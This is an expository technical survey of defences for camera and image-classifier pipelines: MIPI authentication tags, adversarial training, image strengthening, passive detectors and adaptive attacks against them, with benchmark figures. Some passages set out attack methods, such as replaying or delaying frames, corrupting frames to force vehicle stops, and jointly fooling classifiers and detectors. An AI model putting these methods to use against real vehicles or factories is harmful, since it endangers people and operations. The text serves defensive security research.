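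MIPI Alliance's *Introducing the MIPI Security Framework* describes two ways of computing the tag, both based on the AES cipher. One is for simple sensors sending less than about 2 gigabits a second, and the other is for faster sensors with dedicated hardware. A 1920 × 1080 camera sending 12 bits per pixel at 30 frames a second produces about 0.75 gigabits a second, and a 3840 × 2160 camera with the same bit depth and frame rate produces about 3.

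The designer also chooses how often to send a tag. With one tag per frame, the processor cannot verify any of the image until all of it has arrived. With one tag per packet, which usually holds one row of pixels, the processor can detect a problem sooner and locate it. For a 1920 × 1080 frame, 1,080 tags of 16 bytes would add only about half a percent to the data. The added computation, power use and heat are larger concerns in a sensor the size of a fingernail.

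To reduce these, the framework lets designers protect all, part or none of a frame, and change the setting from one frame to the next. A camera can therefore comply with the framework and still send pixels that anyone with access to the cable can alter. Someone assessing a vehicle would need to know which parts of each frame the tag covers, as well as whether the camera supports tags.

The tag also protects a picture only between the point where the tag is made and the point where it is checked. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a company sends its pictures to an online classifier over an encrypted connection. A fake copy of the service's software on the company's own computer alters each picture before encrypting and sending it. A tag added by that computer would be valid for the altered picture, but a tag from the camera would not.

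### Old frames with valid tags

A tag computed from the image alone does not stop an attacker from replaying ten seconds of empty road. To prevent this, the sensor numbers its frames and computes the tag from the number n and the image x together:

t = MAC_k(n, x).

The processor accepts a frame only if the tag is correct and n is higher than the last number it accepted. If it has just accepted frame 4,517, it rejects a recording of frame 3,000. Changing the recording's number to 4,518 also fails, because the tag was computed with 3,000. The key has to change whenever the count restarts, or old recordings would become usable again.

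A counter does not reveal delay. Suppose an interceptor holds each frame one millisecond longer than the one before. The numbers still arrive in order and the gaps between frames barely change, but after 2,000 frames, a little over a minute, the car is using images that are two seconds old. At 100 kilometres an hour, it travels 56 metres in that time. A time limit on the gap between frames would not detect this, but a timestamp inside the tag would, provided the sensor and processor have synchronized clocks that the attacker can't adjust.

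A counter also needs to be protected with a secret key. According to Image Sensors World's *MIPI CSE Adds Functional Safety to Automotive Image Sensor Interface* (2021), the first version of MIPI's Camera Service Extensions (CSE) had a frame counter to detect lost or repeated frames, but protected it with a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a checksum for catching transmission errors. A CRC uses no key, so an attacker who renumbers an old frame can compute a new CRC to match.

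MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE* still lists the frame counter among the second version's safety features, separately from its security features. The specification is open only to members, so outsiders cannot easily confirm that the keyed tag covers a frame number. It very likely covers something similar, since the faster of the two tag methods is secure only if a value that never repeats goes into each tag.

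### Standards and vehicles in 2026

The second version of CSE, which added authentication, dates from April 2024. MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* reports that the last of the framework's four specifications came out in December 2025. This last specification protects the commands the processor sends to the sensor. Without it, an attacker might be able to ruin a picture by changing the exposure, and the sensor would still give the picture a valid tag.

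MIPI had expected this specification to enter adoption in early 2024, so its later dates may be unreliable. It scheduled updates to two of the other specifications for mid-2026, and the companion documents needed to use them fully for later that year. The updates halve the number of messages the sensor and processor exchange before secure video can start, so a camera is ready sooner after the car is switched on.

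Chip makers can already buy the technology, as Synopsys' *Securing Camera Data* advertises a ready-made design for the second version of CSE. But a specification and a product for sale do not show that cars on the road authenticate their cameras, and car makers rarely publish such details. According to MIPI, manufacturers traditionally concentrated on keeping people out of the vehicle and left the electronics inside largely unprotected. New models take years to develop, so most cars in use in 2026 probably predate the framework.

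### Forcing the verifier to reject

Authentication stops an attacker from passing off a false frame, but it makes it very easy to get a frame rejected. The attacker only has to change one bit, which requires no key, copy of the classifier or calculation. They may not even need to touch the cable. *Anti-ESIA* (2024) describes radio interference that disrupts pixel data inside the camera's circuits from a distance. If the interference struck after the sensor had computed a frame's tag, the tag check would fail. According to the paper, attackers have not yet widely used such methods.

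Corrupting frames can blind the camera just as cutting the cable would, but it also lets an attacker choose the moment, stop before anyone investigates and make the fault look like a loose connector. Using both a CRC and a keyed tag can help distinguish tampering from noise. In the second version of CSE, the sensor applies security first and the CRC afterwards, so a noisy cable normally makes both checks fail. Random damage gets past a 32-bit CRC only about once in four billion times. A frame that passes the CRC but fails the tag suggests that somebody altered it and then repaired the checksum, or that the two ends have different keys. A careful attacker would leave the CRC broken so that the tampering looks like noise.

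How much the attacker gains depends on what the system does when a frame fails the check. The worst choice is to use the frame anyway, because the attacker can then get a false image accepted by making its tag fail. Keeping only the rows that passed is safer, but it lets the attacker choose which rows are removed, such as those showing a pedestrian.

For a frame or two, a car can rely on the last good image and its estimate of how everything is moving. At 100 kilometres an hour it travels 2.8 metres in three frames, or a tenth of a second. That is tolerable, but continuing for two seconds would be reckless, so the car soon has to rely on other cameras, radar or laser sensors, slow down, hand control to the driver or stop. These responses need to be safe even when they happen often, because an attacker can trigger them to make the car stop on a motorway. Other cameras help less if they share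 the same cable or are affected by the same interference.

A factory line can recover more easily, since the part is still there and the camera can photograph it again. If the second frame also fails, the line can send the part to a person for inspection or stop. It should not pass the part by default, or an attacker could get a cracked casting through by corrupting its picture. But human inspection has limited capacity. On a line that makes one part a second, ten minutes of corrupted frames leave 600 parts waiting, and a competitor or an extortionist may corrupt frames solely to cause that delay.

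## Adversarial training and images strengthened before sending

If a verifier rejects altered frames, an attacker can stop a car or a production line by corrupting the frames. A classifier that labels altered images correctly avoids this problem because it never rejects anything. The usual way to build one is *adversarial training*, in which the developer attacks the training images and teaches the classifier to label the altered versions correctly. Moon and colleagues also have the sender change each image slightly before sending it, to make it harder to attack.

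### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss L, a number that is high when the classifier f_θ gives the correct label y a low probability. Adversarial training replaces each image x with the worst version of it that the perturbation budget allows:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

*Auto-ART* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with this form and its standard test, which uses CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8, the most that any pixel value may change. Papers usually write this budget as 8/255 because they scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1.

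Developers can't try every possible perturbation, so they approximate the inner maximum with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps. Suppose the training image shows a horse, and one of its 3,072 colour values is 120. The program starts with a random change within the budget, such as +3, which gives 123. It then calculates whether raising or lowering the value would increase the loss. If raising it would, the program adds 2 to reach 125, then 127. Another step would give 129, which is 9 above the original and exceeds the budget of 8, so the program cuts it back to 128.

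All 3,072 values move at once, and any of them can change direction between steps. After ten steps, the program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture, which is still labelled "horse". The next time it uses the same photograph, it has to compute a new perturbation, because the weights have changed.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used these settings for their own classifiers in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They estimate that each training iteration takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Taking a single large step needs much less compute, but it can fail completely.

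*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares plain single-step training with a modified version. The table gives *clean accuracy*, the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly, and *robust accuracy*, the share it still labels correctly under attack. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and an image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four.

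| Budget ε | Plain: clean | Plain: robust | Modified: clean | Modified: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.81% | 74.72% | 89.02% | 76.14% |
| 4 | 87.86% | 61.58% | 85.71% | 62.12% |
| 8 | 84.89% | 0.00% | 79.81% | 42.43% |

At a budget of 8, the plain method produced a classifier that appeared to work normally on ordinary images but failed on every attacked one. It had learned to resist the single-step attack used in training but not stronger attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes another single-step method, which collapsed in about half its training runs until its developers added a safeguard. Four runs with the safeguard on a small network averaged 50.45%, and none collapsed.

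The choice of attack also affects the result. At a budget of 8, the modified classifier in the table scored 51.31% against 50 steps of PGD, almost nine points more than against AutoAttack. According to *Auto-ART*, AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 published defences and often found them over ten points weaker than claimed.

### A distance, a budget and a label

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for changes of a certain kind and size. Two common tests on CIFAR-10 measure size differently. One allows each value to change by up to 8 levels, and the other limits the square root of the summed squared changes to 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 127.5 levels. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8 levels satisfies the first limit but reaches about three and a half times the second.

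An attacker on the cable doesn't have to stay within either limit. The universal perturbation in the USB attack stayed within 8 levels, but an attacker can use 30 if nobody is watching the feed.

The training formula also keeps the label y fixed while the image changes. That is wrong for a nodule added to a CT scan, and sometimes wrong in the standard CIFAR-10 test too. In a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people labelled pictures that AutoAttack had altered to fool the team's best classifier. From their answers, the team estimated that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images. In one example, people disagreed that an altered picture of a horse showed a horse. A classifier that still answers "horse" gets credit in the test, although a person might reasonably call that answer wrong.

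### Correcting the label without reporting the change

Adversarial training needs no secret key or trusted source, so the operator can use the classifier on images from any camera, including old cameras that cannot sign images. Adversarial training can also help with small changes made before an image is marked, such as faint interference inside the sensor, which a signature would certify as part of the image.

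However, the classifier does not indicate that an image was altered, because if it works as intended, its output is the same with and without tampering. A factory could label altered images correctly for months and never learn that someone was on its network, while the attacker kept trying new perturbations. The altered images may also go into an archive or to another program that has not been adversarially trained.

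A verifier, by contrast, reports the change but cannot recover the correct label, so the system must find another image or do without one. An operator can use both by checking each image with the verifier and passing the accepted ones to a robust classifier, which then only has to handle changes that the verifier permits or misses.

### Moving the image instead of the weights

Moon and colleagues consider people who upload photographs to a service that tags them automatically. An interceptor wants the service to attach a wrong tag, perhaps an insulting one. Since the sender holds the photograph before the interceptor does, the sender can move it to a nearby point that is harder to attack. If x_o is the original, x_r the strengthened image and x_a the attacked one, the sender's problem is:

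min over x_r of [ max over x_a of L(x_a, c(x_o)) ], with ‖x_r − x_o‖ ≤ δ and ‖x_a − x_r‖ ≤ ε

The formula closely resembles the one for adversarial training, but the weights stay fixed and the image changes. It is called *bi-level* because one optimisation is nested inside another. The sender has a budget δ and the attacker has a budget ε, and the two are equal in the experiments.

The sender usually has no correct label for a holiday photograph, so the method uses the classifier's output, c(x_o), instead. If the classifier labels a fox as a dog, strengthening the image makes that wrong label harder to change.

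The procedure starts from the original or from a random point within δ of it, then repeats these steps 100 times:

1. Add random noise within ε to the current image and run 20 steps of PGD to find an attacked version.
2. Calculate how changing the current image would lower the loss on that attacked version.
3. Change the image in that direction, keeping every value within δ of the original.

The second step has to trace the effect of a change through all 20 steps of the attack, which would normally require second derivatives and a lot of memory. When the budget limits the largest change to any value, the attack uses only the sign of each slope, so the second-derivative terms vanish.

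A worst-case loss of at most 0.69 (−log 0.5) means the classifier gives the original label at least half the probability for every change within the attacker's budget. Among correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, 99.3% met this limit after strengthening. But the team estimated the worst case with PGD, so a stronger attack could produce a higher loss.

The procedure takes 2,000 attack steps per image. Someone uploading a photograph may be willing to wait, but this is too slow for a camera with 33 milliseconds per frame. The sender also needs a copy of the classifier, so the service would have to give one to every user, including any attacker who signs up. If the service did the strengthening itself, the sender would have to transmit the originals unprotected.

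### Results against two attackers

Moon and colleagues tested two attackers. One knows the classifier but not that the sender has strengthened the image, and the other knows both. They used an adversarially trained classifier and one they had retrained for strengthened images. The retraining moves each training image one step towards an easier point before attacking it, so the original does not have to be hard to attack. The table gives accuracies under AutoAttack, with budgets of 8 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet.

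| Test | Classifier | Images | No attack | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 86.72% | 51.68% | 51.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained | Strengthened | 86.72% | 81.70% | 86.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained | Strengthened | 88.54% | 82.88% | 88.54% |
| ImageNet | Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 56.24% | 27.52% | 27.52% |
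| ImageNet | Adversarially trained | Strengthened | 56.24% | 47.14% | 56.24% |
| ImageNet | Retrained | Strengthened | 61.01% | 48.24% | 61.01% |

Against the unaware attacker, strengthening the images raised accuracy by 30 points on CIFAR-10 and nearly 20 on ImageNet. Most of the remaining losses occur because AutoAttack is stronger than the attack used to strengthen the images. Against PGD alone, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.23%, almost the same as with no attack.

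The last column is odd because the attacker who knows more does worse. Accuracy on strengthened images under this attack exactly equals accuracy without an attack, so no attempt counted as a success.

The scoring explains this. For the unaware attacker, a wrong label counts as a successful attack if the attacked image is within ε of the strengthened one. For the aware attacker, it counts only if the attacked image is within ε of the original, which the sender has discarded. The aware attacker therefore tries to reconstruct the original by running the strengthening procedure backwards, then attacks the reconstruction.

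Suppose an original value was 100 and the sender raised it to 108. The unaware attacker may move it to any value from 100 to 116, while the aware attacker must keep it between 92 and 108. If the aware attacker guesses that the original was 104 and adds 8, the result is 112, four levels too high. One such value among 3,072 makes the attack count as a failure, even if the classifier gives the wrong label.

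A real attacker would have little reason to care how far the attacked image is from the original. The perturbation budget stands in for changes that people would not notice or that leave the picture's content intact. Once the original is gone, nobody can measure the distance from it. The tagging service receives only one picture, and a picture within 8 levels of the strengthened one will probably look normal.

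Measuring from the original makes some sense because the correct label depends on what the original showed, but the same reasoning would apply to the unaware attacker. An attacker who knows about the strengthening can also run the unaware attack. So under the scoring used for that attack, accuracy against the aware attacker can't be higher than 81.70% on CIFAR-10 or 47.14% on ImageNet, and an attack designed to use that knowledge might lower it further.

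The results for the other distance measure suggest that knowing about the defence helps the attacker. With a limit of 0.5 on the square root of the summed squared changes, a few stray values no longer ruin the attack. Accuracy on strengthened CIFAR-10 images fell from 83.56% against the unaware attacker to 79.48% against the aware one. With the retrained classifier, it fell from 89.32% to 80.79%. Both accuracies against the aware attacker are still higher than the 71.21% for ordinary images, though this attacker had to end up close to an original they had never seen.

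The random starting point also matters. When the procedure starts from the original, the attacker can reconstruct it fairly well. With a random start, about 80% of the reconstructions were near the edge of the allowed distance, leaving little room for an attack. The defence therefore depends on hiding both the original and the random start, but only under a scoring rule that makes the attacker stay near the original.

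The results of another experiment do not depend on what the attacker knows. In *randomized smoothing*, the classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If one label wins by a large enough margin, a mathematical result guarantees, with high probability, that no change within a certain distance can alter the answer. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, strengthening raised the share of images with a correct, guaranteed label from 55.58% to 77.95% on CIFAR-10, and from 12.68% to 27.89% on ImageNet. These guarantees use the summed-squares distance, and the noise they require lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

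Like adversarial training, strengthening a photograph corrects labels without showing the service whether someone altered the photograph on the way. A sender who also wants to sign the photograph has to strengthen it first, because changing the pixels afterwards would invalidate the signature.

### The best results by 2026

The classifiers in those tests are now well behind the best. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, lists a robust accuracy of 44.04% for the original classifier by Madry and colleagues and 0% for one with no adversarial training. In April 2026, the highest confirmed figure was 73.71%, for the 2024 classifier by Bartoldson and colleagues.

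The table gives the best figures on unstrengthened images. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 kinds of object. The ImageNet figure comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares the robust classifiers listed on RobustBench with ordinary ones.

| Test | Budget ε | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 73.71% | 93.68% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 42.66% | 75.22% | RobustBench |
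| ImageNet | 4 | 62.12% | 78.80% | Bunzel |

The ImageNet figure may be a few points too high. It comes from MeanSparse, a method that adds an operation to a classifier after training. Bunzel also gives MeanSparse the top CIFAR-10 score, 75.28%, but RobustBench has lowered that to 73.10% after an attack adapted to the added operation. Similar adapted attacks lowered the scores of another MeanSparse classifier on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100. All three then scored slightly below the classifiers they were built from, so the operation seems to have made the classifiers harder to test without making them more robust. Even with a similar drop, the ImageNet classifier would do much better on ordinary images than the older one did on strengthened images.

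These leading classifiers date from 2023 and 2024, and Bunzel notes that RobustBench had no model newer than 2024. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, claims 76.4% on CIFAR-10 after replacing the last layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier, and 60.6% on ImageNet with a different classifier. The new layer makes abrupt decisions that block the usual attacks, so Wang had to design a special attack to test it. That was the right approach, but a defence that is hard to attack for this reason needs independent testing before anyone relies on these figures.

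Larger models and more data will probably not solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their classifier with 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, which is also about their estimate of human performance. Better training methods could change the compute estimate, but the limit near 90% exists partly because some attacked images no longer match their labels.

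### The cost on unaltered images

Robust classifiers usually make more mistakes on untouched images. Bunzel compared robust classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. With the largest-change budgets used above, the robust classifiers were less accurate on untouched images by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 figure is the least certain, because only 10 of its 38 comparisons used exactly the same design, and the average loss in those 10 was 14 points. The averages also include many older classifiers.

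The best recent adversarially trained classifiers lose less clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. RobustBench lists an ordinary classifier with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The most robust classifier of the same design, trained with 20 million extra synthetic images, has 92.16% clean accuracy and 67.73% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy.

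Whether a loss of 2.62 points is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If a share p of all images is attacked, the robust classifier of that design gives more correct labels overall when:

67.73p > 2.62(1 − p)

The robust classifier makes fewer mistakes in total when p, the fraction of images attacked, is above about 3.7%, or one image in 27. Below that, its extra mistakes on untouched images outnumber the attacks it withstands. Counting all mistakes equally is too simple, because an attacker will choose the images where a wrong label does the most harm. A car maker might accept several more misread parking signs to prevent one attack on a stop sign. The operator has to estimate p from a source other than the classifier's labels, because they do not show which images were attacked.

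## Detectors that see only the received image

A *passive detector* tries to identify altered images using only the received image. If it succeeds, an operator can use it to measure how often attacks happen. It needs no signature, watermark or help from the camera, so it can also check old photographs and unsigned CT scans. But it has nothing to compare the image with, so it works only if altered images differ from genuine ones in some way that the attacker can't remove.

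### What the detectors look for

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which computes numbers called *activations* from the output of the layer before. Some detectors compare these activations with those of genuine images. For example, if a classifier labels a picture "truck" but the activations in its last layers are unlike those of the trucks in the training set, the detector raises an alarm. Simpler detectors use only the classifier's confidence. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, note that a detector built on activations may stop working when the operator upgrades the classifier, because the new network produces different activations.

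Other detectors change the image slightly and check whether the classifier's answer stays the same. *Toward Universal Detection of Adversarial Examples via Pseudorandom Classifiers* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes one called *feature squeezing*, which smooths the image or reduces its number of colour levels, then compares the classifier's probabilities before and after. Suppose an attacked picture of a horse gets 0.90 for "truck" and 0.08 for "horse", and the smoothed copy gets 0.15 and 0.83. The differences add up to 1.5 out of a possible 2, well above any sensible threshold. For an ordinary picture of a horse, the total should be close to 0.

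A detector can also examine the pixels alone, without using the classifier. Schöttle and colleagues used a filter from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in pictures. It predicts each pixel by adding half of each of its four nearest neighbours and subtracting a quarter of each diagonal neighbour. If all eight neighbours are 100, the prediction is 200 − 100 = 100, so a pixel of 108 gives an error of 8. The detector averages these errors over the whole image, giving more weight to smooth areas.

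The alarm threshold was the highest score among 50,000 genuine handwritten digits from MNIST, and no genuine image in the tests exceeded it. The table gives the share of attacked images that the filter caught. The budget is a fraction of the full range from black to white.

| Budget | Attacks on an ordinary classifier | Attacks on an adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
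| 0.10 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 84.8% |

Attacks on the adversarially trained classifier changed neighbouring pixels more evenly, which kept them closer to the filter's predictions. The two defences worked well together because the filter caught most of the large changes that the classifier could not withstand. Accuracy never fell below 96% at any budget tested. However, these attacks targeted only the classifier. The filter's score averages positive and negative errors, so an attacker who knew about the filter could probably make the errors cancel out.

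### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Some had never worked as well as their designers thought. One looked for patterns rare in genuine MNIST images but common in attacked ones. The difference was in the border, which is almost always pure black in MNIST until an attack changes it slightly. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the difference disappeared. The black borders might also have helped the steganalysis filter, which was tested only on MNIST.

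Carlini and Wagner's usual attack looks for an image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′),

where ℓ is low when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label, and c sets how much that matters compared with keeping the change small. To include a detector, they combined it with the classifier into a single network. For a classifier with ten labels, the combined network has an eleventh output for "altered", equal to

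(D + 1) × the highest of the ten label scores,

where D is the detector's score, positive for an alarm and negative otherwise. If "truck" has the highest score, 12, and D is 0.5, the eleventh output is 18 and the answer is "altered". If the attacker can bring D down to −0.5, the eleventh output falls to 6 and the answer is "truck". Running the usual attack on the combined network therefore produces images that fool both parts at once.

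One of the ten defences was already a single network of this kind, a digit classifier trained with an extra class for altered images. It caught 98.5% of attacks made without knowledge of it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly, they succeeded every time, and the average change to the image was only 10% larger than for an undefended classifier. They also tested an attacker who knew the method but had no copy of the network, and so trained a substitute on different images. Of the attacks on the substitute, 98% also fooled the real network, although the changes were more than twice as large.

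The detector that held up best switches off random parts of the classifier, runs it many times and flags the image if the answers vary. The first attack, on a combined network, failed because the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner then searched for images that many of the randomly reduced networks would all mislabel the same way, and succeeded 98% of the time. Testing only the first attack could have wrongly suggested that the detector worked. On CIFAR-10, the second attack needed changes about five times as large as before, but they were still invisible.

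According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers also defeated seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, and another team then defeated all thirteen of the 2018 to 2020 defences it examined. The defeated defences included robust classifiers as well as detectors.

### From a detector to a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to distrust impressive detection results. Let f be a classifier that can also answer "reject". On an image x, f is robust at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the same label or rejects. Tramèr shows how to turn f into a classifier g that never rejects and is robust at ε/2.

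Given a received image x̂, g first runs f. If f returns a label, g returns it. If f rejects, g searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and returns the label f gives that image.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If f accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If f rejects x̂, the search will find an image that f accepts, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts x. Any image x′ it finds is within ε/2 of x̂, so by the triangle inequality x′ is within ε of x and its label is also correct.

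The same thing happens in error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but correct only one, by choosing the nearer codeword.

The new classifier is far too slow to use. With ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, it has to search up to 9^3,072 images, because each of the 3,072 colour values can change by up to 4 levels in either direction. But it needs no training data beyond what f needed. Tramèr argues that robust classification seems to be limited more by data than by computing power, so even a slow classifier with record robustness would be a surprise. That premise is open to question, because the best classifiers have since improved by using more computing power and more synthetic images together. Still, nobody has shown how to get such a large gain just by searching longer when classifying an image.

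The theorem gives a quick way to check published claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector was paired with a classifier that misclassified 5% of ordinary images. The detector missed up to 19% of attacks and falsely rejected up to 20% of genuine images. Even if none of these errors overlap, the system is robust on at least 56% of images, for changes up to 4.0 in the summed-squares distance. By the theorem, that implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at 2.0, while the best one Tramèr knew of had 10%. More likely, the detector's designers had not attacked it hard enough. Most of the other papers had not tried adaptive attacks at all.

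The same check works for CIFAR-10, where the best confirmed figure is 73.71% at a budget of 8. Claiming a higher figure for a detector at a budget of 16 implies a new record in classification.

The theorem doesn't prove that a good detector is impossible. It also applies only to attacks measured by a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure for an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, doesn't obey it.

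### When genuine images carry a secret mark

Tramèr does not discuss images that a trusted source has marked with a secret key, so the argument below extends his.

If a verifier with the key accepts a marked image x and rejects every image within ε of x that the classifier would mislabel, the verifier and classifier together meet Tramèr's definition of robustness on x. The same search then gives a slow classifier that is robust at ε/2, but only on images the source has marked and only for someone with the key. The proof fails for an unmarked photograph because it requires the verifier to accept the original. A high detection rate on marked images therefore does not imply a breakthrough on natural images, and the record for robust classification on CIFAR-10 is no reason to doubt such a rate.

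Real keyed checks usually guarantee less than this. A 128-bit message authentication code has 2^128 possible values, far fewer than the 9^3,072 images near a CIFAR-10 picture, so a vast number of altered images almost certainly share the original's tag. Tramèr's definition would count each of those with a wrong label as a failure because it exists, even though an attacker without the key cannot feasibly find one, which is why the check is secure in practice. The construction fails here because the slow classifier has the key and unlimited time, so it could find these images.

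Zhu and colleagues point out that no detector can recognise an attack that turns one natural image into another. If the source marks its images, a verifier can still reject the replacement, which has no valid mark.

### Secrets held only by the receiver

Some defences keep a secret in the classifier and leave the images unmarked. In *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020), the defender divides the image into small blocks and rearranges the pixels within each block in a secret order before classifying the image. A block of 4 × 4 pixels has 16! possible orders, or about 21 trillion. An attacker who guesses the wrong order calculates the perturbation for a different classifier from the one the defender uses.

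*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) reports that a similar defence withstood attackers who guessed a key, averaged over 30 keys or trained a substitute classifier with a key of their own. But the defence's designers ran these tests themselves. *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) acknowledges that an attacker who can see the classifier's output can get around the key by sending in slightly different images and keeping the changes that help. It proposes having several classifiers with different keys vote, and reports that this works better than earlier keyed defences.

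Zhu and colleagues use a standard cryptographic function to replace each colour value with 32 bytes computed from the value and a secret key. They also replace the ten labels with the ten five-digit binary codes that contain exactly two 1s. The classifier rejects an image if it outputs any of the other 22 codes. If one such classifier rejects an altered image half the time, five independent ones would all miss it about 3% of the time, though classifiers trained on the same images are unlikely to be fully independent.

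They prove that an attacker who calculates a perturbation for the transformed image learns almost nothing about how to change the real one. The proof does not cover an attacker who queries the classifier or attacks a substitute, so their experiments include both. The method also loses some accuracy on genuine images, because close pixel values such as 120 and 121 become unrelated strings of bytes.

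Defences that hide a random choice from the attacker have a worse record. MagNet, for example, passed each image through one of several networks, chosen at random, to remove perturbations. Zhu and colleagues recount that Carlini and a colleague defeated it with perturbations that carried over from one network to another, and that later researchers did the same to defences with many more random options. An attacker who found a change that worked against most of the options didn't need to know which one the defender had chosen.

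A third approach, described in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), is to train a classifier with deliberate weaknesses, called *trapdoors*. An attack that searches for the easiest way to change the label should exploit one and produce activations that the defender recognises. Zhang, Chang and Lee constructed a classifier that arguably had proper trapdoors but did not draw attacks towards them, in *Detection and Recovery of Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors* (2020).

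Their alternative adds the output of a watermark decoder to the classifier's output. An attacker who raises the combined score for "truck" also unknowingly strengthens the watermark assigned to "truck", which the defender looks for. On CIFAR-10, one standard attack succeeded 1.9% of the time against this defense, compared with 78.5% against MagNet. But an attacker who can separate the classifier from the decoder could attack the classifier alone.

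All these secrets make the classifier harder to study, but none of them would reveal a swapped photograph.

### Tests against informed attackers in 2026

By 2026, some researchers were testing their own detectors with attacks like Carlini and Wagner's. For example, *USAD* (2026) describes an attack that raises the classifier's error while lowering the detection score. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked four common types of detector and one of their own. The table shows how often attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the detector, with a budget of 8 and thresholds set to reject about 5% of genuine images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 resembles CIFAR-10 but has larger images.

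| What the detector uses | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest label probability | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| All label scores ("energy") | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Distance from normal activations | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| A simple model trained on activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| A second, specially trained network | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |

The first four detectors often scored the attacked images as less suspicious than genuine ones. On CIFAR-10, the energy detector gave a random attacked image a lower suspicion score than a random genuine one about 98% of the time.

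The second network starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to give attacked images their original labels. The system rejects an image if this network assigns low probability to the classifier's answer. The second network is therefore an adversarially trained classifier used as a detector. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed the adversarial training, attacks got through 99.8% of the time. This fits Tramèr's result, since the system can detect attacks only as well as the second network can classify attacked images.

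The improvement largely disappeared when the attacks were limited by summed-squares distance instead. With a limit of 3.0, attacks got past the second network 95.6% of the time on CIFAR-10. But that limit allows much larger changes than a budget of 8, which allows a distance of at most 1.74 on CIFAR-10. On STL-10, where the same limit is spread over many more pixels, the rate was 37.6%.

Another kind of detector compares successive images, because an attacker without a copy of the classifier has to send many similar ones. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack got past such a detector only by adding a lot of noise. It argues that this defeats the purpose of the attack, but that may not be true for a camera feed that nobody watches. Consecutive video frames are also similar, so the detector would have trouble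 distinguishing an attack from ordinary footage of a parked car.

### How many alarms are real

Even if attackers don't adapt to the detector, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. In the example of hospital CT scans, with ten tampered images in a million, a detector that catches 99% of them and falsely rejects 1% of genuine images raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

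Published tests can hide this problem because they contain so many attacked images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) covers models that handle both images and text. It uses equal numbers of genuine and attacked images and aims for a 2% false alarm rate. If a detector with that rate caught 99% of attacks, 98% of its alarms in the test would be real. If ten images in a million were tampered with, only about one alarm in 2,000 would be real.

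Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting how many attacks a detector catches when it rejects 1% of genuine images. At that rate, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's second network caught 21.5% of the adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. It would therefore find about two of the ten tampered images, and about one in 4,600 of its alarms would be real.

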